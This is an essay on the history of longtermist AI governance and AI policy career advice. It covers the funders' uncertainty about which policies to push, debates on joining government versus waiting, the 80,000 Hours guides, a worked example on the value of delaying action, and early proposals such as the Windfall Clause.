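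Each bottleneck made the others harder to fix. If there had been more longtermists, they could have done the strategic research. Clearer goals would have let the organisation fund many people who were not longtermists. With neither, it had to give the research to outsiders, but it did not know how to specify the work.

Muehlhauser had learned a lot from forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, and from CSET's studies of the computer chip supply chain and related policy options. He judged that recent work had added a little clarity, but not enough to identify many clearly good goals. Several people, including him, had tried to do better over the previous several years, without obvious success. He advised readers to build skills and credibility for later.

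### A former civil servant's objection

Sam Hilton, commenting as weeatquince, was surprised to hear that people had tried the work and found it so hard. *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025) gives the writer's first name as Sam and describes running the secretariat of a British parliamentary group from 2019 to 2021. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies risks of human extinction, lists Sam Hilton as the group's coordinator. He had spent five years as a policy adviser in the civil service, where he led the civil nuclear safety policy team and worked on financial stability at the Treasury.

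In his comment on *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Hilton argued that hardly anyone had attempted this kind of goal-setting and that it was reasonably tractable. He knew how governments plan for the long term in other fields, and he saw very little similar work in longtermist writing on AI. He would have expected lists of plausible goals, consensus-building exercises, near-term scenarios, and simulations in which participants try out decisions.

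He had also asked people at GovAI, CSET and other organisations about gaps in the research. They repeatedly told him that nobody was working out policy goals and the measures to reach them, or that this was a job for some other organisation. This is his most telling evidence, because Open Philanthropy was funding several of these groups partly to provide strategic research or policy advice. If Hilton's contacts were right, some of the shortage came from a poor division of labour rather than the difficulty of the questions.

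Hilton had found it fairly easy to set goals himself. One was that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when a critical period arrived. He used this goal to derive more specific measures, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems. He expected most longtermists to agree with both the goal and the measures.

Muehlhauser replied two days later. He agreed that little of this work was going on at any one time, but said a fair amount had been done over the years and never published. It had usually failed to convince people who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. He said there was no consensus even on goals like Hilton's, which he summarised as making governments "generically smarter about AI policy". Some critics thought such goals would do harm, while others thought only that they would not matter much.

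Hilton and Muehlhauser judged success differently. Hilton wanted a goal good enough to act on, which is what a civil servant usually needs. Muehlhauser asked whether a piece of work had changed the minds of people who started from other assumptions. That test is very demanding, and private papers are unlikely to pass it because few critics see them. Hilton was still surprised by the lack of progress and asked for more of the work to be public, which would at least have let outsiders check where the arguments failed.

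Muehlhauser was probably right that many longtermists did not agree with Hilton's goal, and he was in a better position to know. But the objection that a goal will not matter much implies only that a grant would do little good, whereas sign uncertainty means that it might do harm. Open Philanthropy had also given CSET $55 million, largely because it wanted policymakers to be well informed. It had therefore already backed something very close to Hilton's goal without waiting for the veterans to agree.

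Hilton had one correction to Muehlhauser's summary. He thought officials needed good incentives and the freedom to act, as well as intelligence. Without these, a government might understand the risks of AI and still do nothing. CSET's briefings could improve what officials knew, but could do much less about their incentives or their freedom to act.

### The funder looks back in 2025

By 2025 the organisation was much more ready to support particular policies. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen recalled that few ways to improve the outcome of transformative AI had been obvious when the work began. They quoted Muehlhauser's questions about regulation and speed to show how deep the uncertainty had been, and attributed the shortage of options to the field's youth. Youth is only part of the explanation, because in 2021 the field had been growing for six years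 and Muehlhauser thought its members might be agreeing less than before.

Berger and Oehlsen defended funding people who disagreed with one another about both the risks and the remedies. This is a good policy for research, where one group can expose another's mistakes. Two groups the organisation funded had recently published papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether AI makes biological attacks easier, and policymakers were better off with both. The policy works less well for advocacy, since two campaigns for opposite laws may cancel each other out.

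They listed several changes since the early years. AI had advanced rapidly, the heads of leading AI companies had publicly acknowledged the risk of catastrophe, and researchers had begun to observe some of the predicted misbehaviour in real systems. AI had also become far more important in international politics. They now thought governments had many policy levers that they "can and should use right now". The work they valued included proposals, such as California's bill SB 53, to make large AI developers adopt certain safety and security practices.

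This differs greatly from Karnofsky's position in 2016, but Berger and Oehlsen did not claim to have settled Muehlhauser's questions. They still saw substantial disagreement about how different policies would affect the risks, and they were usually sceptical of regulation that did little about the worst risks. They also thought it very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, so the worry about handing the lead to less careful states remained. They favoured rules aimed at the largest developers and the gravest dangers, which are much easier to assess than "tighter regulation" in general.

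In 2026 the organisation, renamed Coefficient Giving, was also recruiting grantmakers and "policy entrepreneurs" for a separate team on US AI policy. Such a team would have had far fewer policy proposals to promote in 2020.

The last essay of the 2025 series, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), reports "many more concrete opportunities" than in the recent past. It attributes this to new AI capabilities, a larger supply of qualified researchers and a greater political appetite for advocacy. The essay was also an appeal to donors, so its examples from ten years of grants are presumably among those the organisation was proudest of. None of them is a law. They include CSET's public data on AI and computer chips, tests for dangerous capabilities that national AI safety institutes had adopted, early policy research on the security of AI hardware, and courses that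 had trained more than 4,500 people.

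## What were people in government supposed to push for?

Someone who took Flynn's advice and found a job in a ministry or a congressional office around 2019 would have heard several suggestions about what to do there, but none was a bill to push for. They could support the few measures that looked safe, help colleagues understand AI, stop harmful policies, work on present-day AI problems in the hope that this would matter later, or wait.

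### A request for plans

Soon after CSET opened in 2019, a sceptic on an online forum asked for links to actual plans and proposals in AI policy. The sceptic could think of very few things governments could do about the central problems of extinction risk from AI. One member replied with a reading list that included research agendas, a report on malicious uses of AI, and CSET's early work on China and immigration. They warned that publications could lag well behind the thinking of the people who ran the institutes, and suggested emailing those people. Emailing them was a sensible step for a researcher, but it was of little use to an official who needed something to show a minister.

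Another member was surprised by the question, because several kinds of helpful action seemed obvious. Governments could:

- fund safety research
- build safe AI systems themselves
- forbid anyone to deploy an AI system above a certain amount of computation without a thorough review of whether it might turn against humanity
- appoint a board of investigators to evaluate every powerful system once a year

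Yet this member did not think there was "a concrete plan that I would want a government to start on today". They expected such plans to appear once researchers knew more and the risk was clearer.

The rule about computation already looked like a law, but its threshold was a placeholder, "X", and its main requirement was a review that nobody had designed. The sceptic argued that a government should insist on the review if people knew how to do it well, but that otherwise the law would be security theatre.

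The sceptic argued more broadly that governments can enforce only clear standards that everyone recognises, and that AI safety had none. A tax or ban on unsafe systems would make sense if researchers had a proven way to make AI safe, if developers could save money by ignoring it, and if no single project was far ahead of the others. Otherwise, the only useful policy the sceptic could imagine was a global coalition that built safe AI together and outlawed everyone else's attempts, which seemed totally implausible at the time. The sceptic was only 60% to 75% convinced of this.

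The other member replied that it should be much easier to tell whether a system is safe than to make one safe, so regulators could be cautious. This is their most important disagreement. If the claim is right, a review could be useful long before anyone solves the technical problem, because a regulator could refuse any system it had doubts about. But the member admitted that the claim was mostly intuition.

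The sceptic did accept one reason to work in government. Politicians would probably interfere in AI development anyway, and careful people inside government might make that interference more limited and more sensible.

### Safe measures and better-informed colleagues

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* made robust recommendations, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races, but only a few officials could act on them. An official at a science agency could steer grants towards safety research, but one in a transport ministry could do little about an arms race. The forum sceptic doubted that even the grants would help, because officials could not tell promising safety research from work that was only labelled as safety research. The other member pointed out that agencies can ask experts to choose. The experts, however, disagreed about which approaches were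 promising.

Helen Toner argued in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, that far more officials could help their colleagues understand AI. Toner, who helped found CSET and was its director of strategy, described policymakers as overworked, with no time to think through their options. She saw CSET's advantage as having the time to study an issue and work out specific changes that a busy official could adopt, and did not expect it to contribute mainly through brilliant new ideas.

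Toner thought trying to carry out a grand AI strategy through the government would be "kind of dicey" even if the government cooperated. She preferred to influence many small decisions. Her example, which she admitted was grandiose, was Robert Kennedy's role in the Cuban missile crisis. According to the biographer Robert Caro, Kennedy influenced the decisions because he thought more about civilians than the others in the room. He needed no policy proposal for this, but he was the president's brother, and few people who enter government to work on AI will have that kind of access.

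CSET had also made recommendations within months of opening. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to develop a national test bed for AI products and to set technical standards for safety and reliability. Toner expected institutions around the world to adopt such standards once they existed. These requests named an agency and a task, so they were much closer to concrete policy proposals than Flynn's recommendations. They also suggest an answer to the forum sceptic, because officials can help to write clear standards if governments can't act without them.

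Officials could also inform researchers, as Carey's objection to Flynn implied. Perry and Uuk (2019) argued in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* that the field should study how governments make policy, as well as which policies they should adopt.

Informing people doesn't always help, because they may draw the wrong conclusion. An official who learns how powerful AI could become may decide that their country must build it first. Information is most likely to help when it corrects a mistake in a decision someone is about to make.

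### Stopping harmful policies

For its career guide *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023), 80,000 Hours asked federal employees whether they had been able to influence the government. Most of the mid-level and senior employees could give an example of doing a lot of good. Some had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, and others had saved hundreds of millions. But they said they were rarely responsible for remarkably good things. More often, they thought they had helped by preventing policies that would have done unintended harm.

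80,000 Hours expected the same pattern in AI policy and found it encouraging, since officials could do good without starting anything new. But it could not check the stories and did not report how many people it interviewed. Officials who block a policy also never see what it would have done, so they may overestimate the harm they prevented.

An official can often stop a bad policy without having a better one. Toner gave an example from her testimony to a congressional commission on China. She thought such commissions tended to treat AI like a rocket, a technology that the United States could keep within its borders. She warned that restrictions on foreign researchers or on publishing would be very hard to enforce and would drive some of the best people to countries such as Canada and Britain, making it harder for America to keep developing the technology. She could argue this without an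 alternative plan because she was judging the restrictions by their supporters' own goal.

Judging a policy by its effect on transformative AI is much harder. Whether blocking a policy would help or harm is as uncertain as whether promoting it would. An official who blocked a policy with the same odds as Muehlhauser's riskier grant might prevent some harm, but would lose 20 units of benefit on average. Even the restrictions that Toner opposed might look better to someone who wanted AI to develop more slowly, unless the researchers continued the same work abroad.

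80,000 Hours acknowledged part of this problem, warning that people who gained influence might not know how to use it well, except perhaps to prevent "obviously bad things". This exception may not cover much in AI policy, since Flynn had heard plausible arguments even for invasive surveillance.

It is still reasonable for an official to block a policy when they have no idea how it will turn out. Supporters can usually bring a rejected proposal back, but a policy already in force may be hard to undo, as Flynn warned. Blocking doubtful policies is a poor general rule, though, because AI companies keep working while governments do nothing, and a policy window may close before anyone brings the proposal back.

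### Immigration and other present-day issues

In the same interview, the interviewer asked Toner whether the obvious AI policy for the US government was to let more AI scientists into the country. She agreed that it was "the no-brainer if you ignore political considerations". The podcast's summary went further, stating that immigration was then the main policy area that AI advances should affect.

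She based her case on America's unusual ability to attract talent. She had no figures for AI researchers, but a chart of patent holders' migration showed a net gain of around 190,000 for the United States and a net loss of about 50,000 for China. She thought it ludicrous to imagine that flow reversing as long as the United States kept its advantages.

The politics were much harder. An immigration specialist had told Toner that any immigration bill, however small, tends to grow into a comprehensive reform that nobody wants to deal with. So CSET was looking for changes that agencies or the president could make without Congress. It was preparing recommendations on H-1B work visas, green cards, and how the organisations that screen applicants spend their money. An official in the right agency would soon have had quite specific proposals to push for.

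But the policy was an obvious choice only for someone who wanted the United States to lead in AI. 80,000 Hours listed visa restrictions on AI talent, controls on foreign investment, and government research spending among the issues that might affect a race to develop AI, but it did not recommend increasing or reducing any of them. More researchers in America might strengthen relatively careful developers or speed everyone up. Muehlhauser's doubts about the value of speed apply here too.

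Toner did not claim to have settled this question. When Wiblin asked about AI that could reason generally, she replied that it was interesting to read about at weekends but not something she considered in her day job. CSET concentrated on decisions policymakers would face soon, which made its advice more useful to them but left others to work out whether it would also help with transformative AI.

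To choose among present-day issues, 80,000 Hours advised people to look for areas where early decisions were likely to constrain later ones, and to spot traps early, because by the time they were obvious it was often too late. By that test, technical standards are a good choice, since later laws can refer to them and other countries can copy them. The test is generally hard to apply because it requires forecasting which decisions will last. 80,000 Hours also warned that there might be no turning points in the development of AI, or none that an official could influence. It expected the typical person on this path to have little social impact, but recommended the path because a few might have a lot.

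### Ngo and Pace on whether policy careers could matter

Richard Ngo and Ben Pace both wanted to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but they disagreed about whether policy was a good place to do it. They debated this publicly in Berkeley using double crux, a format in which two people look for a claim that would change both their minds. They did not find one at the event. After much more discussion, Ngo described the broader differences behind their views in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, and Pace accepted the wording as broadly accurate. But Ngo admitted that he had spent many more words on his own side, and Pace had thought about policy careers for only 20 to 30 hours.

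Pace believed that since the Industrial Revolution a few small groups had had vastly more impact than the rest. Ngo agreed that success had become this uneven, but did not think impact had. If Facebook had failed, MySpace would have replaced it, so Facebook's founders could become extremely rich without changing the world much.

Pace concluded that talented people should work hard at learning to use strategies with a small chance of enormous success. Ngo replied that an unusual goal does not require unusual methods, just as a start-up with a strange idea should still raise money in the ordinary way. Ngo thought people worried about extinction could often copy what had worked for earlier movements.

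Pace also considered AI policy a poor place to achieve big wins or learn how to achieve them. Ngo thought governments were unusually powerful because they were large and could compel people, and he credited them with driving the development of space technology and the internet. He was also optimistic about access, since the movement had ties to leading universities and technology companies and enough money for extensive lobbying. It lacked widespread popular support and, as Ngo conceded in brackets, knowledge of what to ask for. He thought this made policy research even more valuable. That is a good reason to hire researchers, but it does not help someone already in government who has nothing to propose.

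Ngo made a similar admission about companies. He thought several major AI developers would probably act on suggestions for coordinating to make AI safer, "if we had any".

A reader commenting on *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* estimated that paying for 1% of all federal lobbying in the United States would take about 120 lobbyists and $35 million a year. The reader thought this was far more than AI policy advocates could use at the time, and that spending so much would be a mistake until they had a much clearer idea of which policies would help.

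The disagreement that mattered most for officials was about technology. Pace thought researchers would probably not find a technical way to make advanced AI safe, but that if they did, developers would probably use it well. Ngo thought researchers probably would find one, but that most solutions would still need careful oversight, which he gave about a 50% chance of happening. He also expected advanced AI to arrive later and more gradually. If Pace was right, government could do little about the hardest part of the problem and was not much needed for the rest, whereas if Ngo was right, good officials could determine the outcome. Two people could therefore agree about how government works and still disagree about whether to join it. Ngo's forecast was also close to the one situation in which the forum sceptic thought ordinary regulation would work.

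### Waiting for the right moment

New entrants were often told not to push for anything yet. The 80,000 Hours career profile *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* advised them to spend their first few years learning how government works, meeting people and doing research, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". Its reason was that it is easy to make things worse by accident.

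Karnofsky took a similar view in two essays. In *Call to Vigilance* (2021), he asked readers who agreed that this could be the most important century in history not to rush into action. He wanted them to take whatever robustly good actions they could and otherwise prepare to act when the time came. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (February 2023), he was still nervous about most ways governments might get involved in AI. He thought governments found it harder than companies to abandon rules that no longer made sense, so he mostly wanted them to keep their options open.

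Ngo was clearer about what people would be waiting for. He expected that within a few decades AI would cause political and economic shocks, perhaps through mass unemployment or large security breaches. Governments would panic, and their AI advisers would suddenly have real influence. He took the idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around".

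Friedman's argument depends on somebody producing the ideas beforehand, so it is a poor defence of simply waiting. He thought his job was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until they became politically possible. Ngo likewise hoped that the advisers would have spent decades researching what to recommend. One of his readers suggested that without such preparation, public outrage over a military AI test that went badly wrong might push the government into hasty regulation. The reader saw no reason to expect the resulting law to be better than existing computer crime laws.

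Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. An official could start building that capacity immediately, for example by hiring engineers who can test AI systems or by obtaining the legal power to ask developers what they are building. Both would require a budget and an agency willing to do the work, even before anyone had decided what the rules for AI should be.

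## How did not knowing what to push for shape career advice?

Officials had to do their jobs even if they had no policies to propose, but people who had not yet chosen a career could take work that did not require a proposal. Between 2017 and 2021, advisers recommended research into what governments should do and jobs that built career capital for later.

People in early AI governance did not know which policies to promote, or which offices would matter when the time came to promote them. Research could in principle settle which policies to promote, but even a perfect list would not settle which offices would matter, because that depends on elections, crises and disputes between agencies.

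### Research before advocacy

Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), written for 80,000 Hours, divided the field into research, jobs in government and industry, advocacy, and recruitment. He thought research probably offered more long-term value than advocacy at that point, "given the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote". He added that advocacy might become critical later, if the best policy turned out to need the support of many groups.

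He could not name the best place to carry out AI policy, because that would depend on which policies people developed in the meantime. He therefore advised people considering government jobs to build career capital, aim for senior posts in government or at a major AI company, and move when political power shifted. He expected it to be years before carrying out long-term policy became as urgent as researching it. People without clear credentials could spend those years gaining knowledge and experience.

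80,000 Hours also released a podcast interview about the guide that June, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). Brundage said the field understood better than before what a good proposal would look like, but had nothing "super actionable" yet. He compared it with technical AI safety a few years earlier, where researchers had first agreed on a vocabulary, then written research agendas, and then made progress on some of them. He hoped AI policy would develop the same way.

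The comparison is encouraging but loose. Technical researchers can often test a method on a small AI system, but nobody can test a policy this way when it is meant for AI systems that do not exist yet.

Brundage did sketch one idea, in which developers would accept safety monitoring and follow certain practices in return for access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power. This would give companies a selfish reason to cooperate, unlike a mere appeal to avoid arms races. But he stressed that he had not worked the idea out in full, and he did not say who would run the scheme.

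Wiblin worried that a person might rise in politics and still end up on a congressional committee with no say over AI. Brundage advised being opportunistic and changing jobs when an institution lost its relevance. He recommended the American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowships that place scientists in Congress and federal agencies. He admitted that a fellow might not land in the right office, and that such an office might not exist yet, but getting experience still seemed to him "a pretty robust thing to do". Like Flynn's robust recommendations for governments, this advice was safe largely because it didn't commit anyone to a particular policy.

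### Two hundred people for twenty posts

In January 2019, 80,000 Hours published Niel Bowerman's article on careers in US AI policy, which estimated how many people should prepare for them, according to the charity's archive page *Long-term AI policy*. 80,000 Hours thought it would be valuable to have at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI, because at least 20 senior offices would probably be involved in decisions about it. If a typical entrant had about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, the field needed 200 entrants to produce 20 senior people.

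This calculation comes from the July 2023 revision, and Bowerman may have put it differently in the original. In a 2019 summary, 80,000 Hours said more loosely that there was "room for hundreds of people" to gain experience in jobs that might "one day" let them work on the most important parts of AI policy. By 2023, that sentence no longer included "one day".

The estimate starts from the number of offices and does not depend on any policy proposal. It would be the same whether the people in those offices were going to introduce a licensing system or prevent one. This makes it a sensible way to plan for an unknown agenda, but it also means the figure of 200 does not indicate how much good the 20 successful entrants would do.

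The 10% was a rough guess. 80,000 Hours used a very simple model to calculate that a federal employee in Washington could expect to spend 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the layer of officials just below political appointees. It guessed that its readers had a better than 6% chance of promotion to that level. But senior officials don't necessarily work on AI, and if only half of the people who reached that level worked in an office that did, the field would need 400 entrants to fill the 20 posts.

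The entrants' chances of becoming senior officials are also linked, because many of the most influential posts go to political appointees, who usually leave when the other party wins the presidency. A single election could remove most of the group at once, unless its members had spread across both parties and the permanent civil service. The number of senior officials could therefore fall outside the range of 12 to 28 that 200 entrants would nearly always produce if their chances were independent.

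Even if everything went to plan, 180 of the 200 would never reach a senior role. According to the article, government was still a good career because people would learn management and how to analyse practical problems, and could use their positions to work on pandemics or the risk of war between great powers. But senior officials cover many subjects, so someone working towards those posts would spend most of their time on matters unrelated to AI. Partly for this reason, the 2023 revision recommended that anyone who could get a policy job at a leading AI company choose it over a similar one in Washington. They could learn about AI full time and move into government later.

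### Preparing for a crunch time

In July 2021, Muehlhauser advised longtermists to prepare for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that most affect transformative AI. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. Technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other countries would make many of the decisions, as would the companies with the most computing power. He suggested building credibility over many years of service to be in such a role when crunch time came.

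The range of dates was too wide to plan a career around. Depending on when the crunch came, a student who read the advice in 2021 might have four years to prepare, enough for a master's degree and a first job, or 39, enough to rise to the top of a ministry. Muehlhauser also warned that some of the most important decisions might come before the crunch, when they would be hard to recognise.

Muehlhauser also reversed part of Brundage's sequence. Brundage had encouraged people with research experience to start on the strategic questions directly. Muehlhauser had tried to answer those questions and doubted that several years of such work had brought much clarity. He advised most people to wait until they had studied a wide range of subjects, talked to veterans of the field, and worked in an important government or a leading AI company, ideally both. He therefore treated a government job as part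 of the training for answering the strategic questions, as well as a position from which to use the answers.

That same year, the 80,000 Hours career profile warned newcomers against pushing for a specific proposal, citing the unilateralist's curse. This problem arises when any member of a group can act alone. Suppose ten people separately consider promoting a harmful policy, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them promotes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A group of fairly careful people can therefore be likely to cause harm, because it takes only one person's mistake.

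This is a good argument for caution with publicity. Brundage's guide gave the example of someone who makes an arms race more likely by telling people that AI can give a country a strategic advantage, without saying enough about cooperation. One person can spread that message, and it can't be taken back. The argument is much weaker for legislation, because a bill has to get past committees, both houses of Congress and the president, so a junior aide's bad proposal would usually fail.

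### When waiting is worth it

An example with invented numbers shows what the advice to wait depends on. An official could promote a policy now that has a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Acting now is worth:

(0.55 × 100) − (0.45 × 100) = 10 units

If the official waits, there is a 50% chance that they will still be in a position to act later. By then, researchers may have found out whether the policy is good or harmful. An official who knows this can promote the policy only if it is good, which makes the opportunity worth 0.55 × 100 = 55 units. If the researchers have not found out, it is still worth 10. When q is the chance that they find out in time, waiting is worth:

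0.5 × [55q + 10(1 − q)] = 5 + 22.5q units

This is more than 10 when q is greater than 5 ÷ 22.5, or about 22%. On these numbers, research would not need to be very promising to justify the delay. But small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption changed | Chance of learning the answer needed for waiting to win |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| A policy adopted later has effects one-fifth smaller | 33% |
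| The official has a 25% chance of still being in position | 67% |
| The policy has a 70% chance of being good | Waiting never wins |

In the last case, acting now is worth 40 units, while waiting is worth only 35 even if the researchers are certain to find the answer. An official with a 50% chance of keeping their position should never wait if the policy has more than a two-thirds chance of being good. The advice therefore made most sense for policies that seemed about as likely to be bad as good, such as a national AI laboratory, and less sense for a modest reporting duty, which was unlikely to do serious harm.

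The model leaves out what other people do in the meantime. If cautious officials say nothing, someone else may secure a worse policy that is hard to remove, so waiting could have negative value. If someone else would have secured the same policy, acting early achieves little. The model also assumes that the answer comes from researchers, regardless of what officials do. But sometimes a government can learn whether a policy works only by trying it, in which case q would fall if everyone waited.

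In his guide, Brundage recognised some of these drawbacks. He wanted the strategic questions answered urgently because policies can take a long time to carry out and some questions are easier to deal with before people's views and interests harden. He told Wiblin that not acting also had risks. He advised people to gain confidence gradually rather than stay ignorant or wait until they were complete experts.

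The example also describes someone who already has influence. A graduate in 2019 could not have got a policy adopted, so they lost little by preparing instead of acting immediately. Building career capital was sound advice for a beginner's first few years, but a senior official who followed it could lose the chance to act, since their influence might end with the next election.

Waiting for a good proposal is also less risky for a large group than for one person. Each official might have only a small chance of being in the right office at the right time, but researchers with a good proposal need only a few of them to be there. This is the best argument for recruiting 200 people, though it still depends on the researchers finding a proposal for them to promote.

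### Few research jobs and little clarity

Research was the more direct response to the shortage, but there were few places to do it. Brundage's guide includes a nearly complete list of organisations that were doing serious long-term policy research or might soon start. The version now online, which 80,000 Hours has edited since 2017, lists eight, three of which are AI developers. Wiblin told Brundage that he quite often met very able people who wanted to do this work but had few places to apply. Brundage suggested working in a related field in the meantime, and expected the number of jobs to grow as it had in technical safety.

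By late 2021, openings for researchers had increased only a little. According to the career profile that 80,000 Hours published that year, it had until recently been very hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of its top 30 or so people. Some organisations had begun to hire junior staff, but competition was fierce. Policy jobs, by contrast, could absorb hundreds of people. Most readers therefore had little choice but to build career capital instead of doing research.

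Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at Open Philanthropy, suggested a way around this in an appendix to Brundage's guide. Because the field was so undeveloped, he thought a very self-directed person might make progress alone. He considered it reasonable to spend 50 to 500 hours, or about one week to three months of full-time work, on a strategic question as a test of ability. One of his questions was how governments, companies and researchers could respond to each of the most plausible scenarios for transformative AI.

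A test like that could show whether someone was good at the work, but it was unlikely to settle a question that the field's veterans still disagreed about. More funding alone would not have created enough research jobs, because the field also lacked mentors and well-defined projects for newcomers.

If q was low, as Muehlhauser's experience suggests, the case for waiting was weaker than its supporters implied. But people could also learn outside strategy research, and Brundage thought there was "no substitute" for working in or around governments or companies. Books leave out much of what a policy researcher needs to know, such as which officials matter and which ideas are politically impossible.

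Technical knowledge helps only if it reaches the people writing proposals. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* (2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, explained why it often doesn't. Companies traditionally send someone who understands politics to deal with governments, and that person consults someone at head office who understands the technology, but neither learns enough from the other. Clark spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends directly to policymakers.

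He recommended that beginners write newsletters on AI for a narrow policy audience, since political staff in every country he had visited told him they needed more to read. Writing one is an easy way to build career capital. Writers can test their ideas and meet people they may later want to work with, without having settled on a policy first.

In the same interview, Brundage criticised the distinction he had drawn in his own guide between short-term issues, such as driverless cars, and long-term ones. He had valued work on short-term issues mainly for the experience and credibility it gave. By 2019 he thought the division was "super overblown". Both kinds of issue involved many of the same organisations and possibly the same policy steps, such as setting up connections between AI laboratories and managing computing power. He also saw growing evidence that AI would advance gradually. If he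 was right, the rules that people worked on in ordinary AI policy jobs might later apply to much more powerful systems, so those jobs did more than build career capital.

### The same advice for different reasons

Governments became much more interested in regulating AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* still described a lot of uncertainty about the best strategies, though parts of the field seemed to be converging on some ideas.

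80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025, is more specific. It advises readers to choose the AI issue that worries them most and look for policies that address it. For catastrophic misuse, it suggests liability rules or insurance that rewards companies for better safeguards. For an AI takeover, it suggests compulsory safety tests before a company deploys a powerful model. A footnote explains that these are examples and that the guide does not rank them as the most important policies.

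80,000 Hours' first recommendation is still to build career capital. An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering telephones, but 80,000 Hours thinks the contacts, credentials and practical knowledge gained there may help more than an AI policy job that offers less of them. It now justifies this advice by how Washington works. Officials rely on people they know and trust, and nobody can predict when a policy window will open. When Covid-19 arrived, specialists who had worked on biological threats for years were almost immediately in demand as advisers, and anyone who took up the subject then would have been too late.

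The shortage of proposals was one of the main reasons for the advice to build career capital, but never the only one. Brundage had already stressed contacts and practical knowledge in 2017, which helps explain why the advice stayed the same after the shortage became a weaker reason for it. The shortage mattered more for his preference for research over advocacy and for the later warning against pushing specific proposals. The 2025 guide has moved away from both. It lists advocacy organisations among the most promising places to work, and *The US AI policy landscape* notes that persistent advocacy can make a large difference to policies whose benefits are spread thinly across the public.

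The guide also allows less time for preparation. In 2017 Brundage thought a doctorate was often worth the years it took, but by 2025 the advice was that it was generally not worth it for a policy career. 80,000 Hours recommends that people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years specialise in AI earlier, through a shorter master's degree, a fellowship or a job in Congress. *The US AI policy landscape* adds in a footnote that building some career capital is often still worthwhile, unless someone is highly confident that human-level AI will arrive very soon. It also suggests that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful.

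In a more recent guide, *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours describes carrying out policies as "often a bigger bottleneck" than thinking of them. It still warns that government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other jobs in AI governance. It uses the opioid crisis to show how a popular policy can disappoint. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescription drugs while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. The guide tells applicants they may never know whether a policy they helped pass did any good.

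## Which usable proposals already existed before 2023?

Writers had been suggesting ways to govern advanced AI since at least 2000, although career advisers thought there were few good proposals to promote. Perry and Uuk listed more than a dozen suggestions in their literature review. Many concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. Joy called for a complete moratorium on AGI research in 2000. Hibbard and Hughes wanted regulators to prevent harmful AGI, Wilson wanted a treaty, and Yampolskiy and Fox wanted review boards at universities. Shulman and Dewey each recommended worldwide surveillance to find rogue AGI projects. McGinnis wanted the United States to speed up research on friendly AGI, which Joy's moratorium would have ruled out.

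Ideas of this kind were still far from concrete policy proposals. Perry and Uuk gave the example of Goertzel's suggestion that a limited AI could watch the world and prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. They asked whether a legislature would ever pass such a policy, whether it would still work after passing through the legislature and the executive, and whether the surveillance would come to be used for other purposes.

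### Proposals for AI companies

Some later proposals were much more detailed. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. Carrick Flynn, who co-wrote it, had described concrete policy work as on hold two years earlier.

The amount would depend on a firm's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It would owe:

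- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion a year. For a firm with a 1% chance of ever earning such profits, the estimated expected cost is about $649 million in present money, roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

O'Keefe and colleagues also considered whether a firm could legally make the promise, since American company law requires managers to act in the company's interests. Courts judge a decision by what managers could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which look very generous in hindsight but were reasonable at the time. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, although the company had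 been worth only about $100 million earlier that year.

The proposal still had large gaps. O'Keefe and colleagues had not settled who would distribute the money, and they worried that firms would use accounting tricks or contractual loopholes to avoid paying. They called drafting proper monitoring and enforcement "a significant task". They thought the clause had an advantage over a new tax, because supporters had to convince only individual firms rather than win a political majority. But this also meant that people in government had nothing to introduce. More than three years later, *Democratising AI* (2023) still discussed the clause as a proposal that firms might adopt voluntarily.

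In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) addressed the problem that outsiders often cannot check whether an AI developer keeps its promises. They wanted developers to make claims precise enough to test against evidence. The report lists 59 contributors, including Flynn, Toner, Dafoe, Leung and Clark, with a note that being listed does not imply agreement with all of it.

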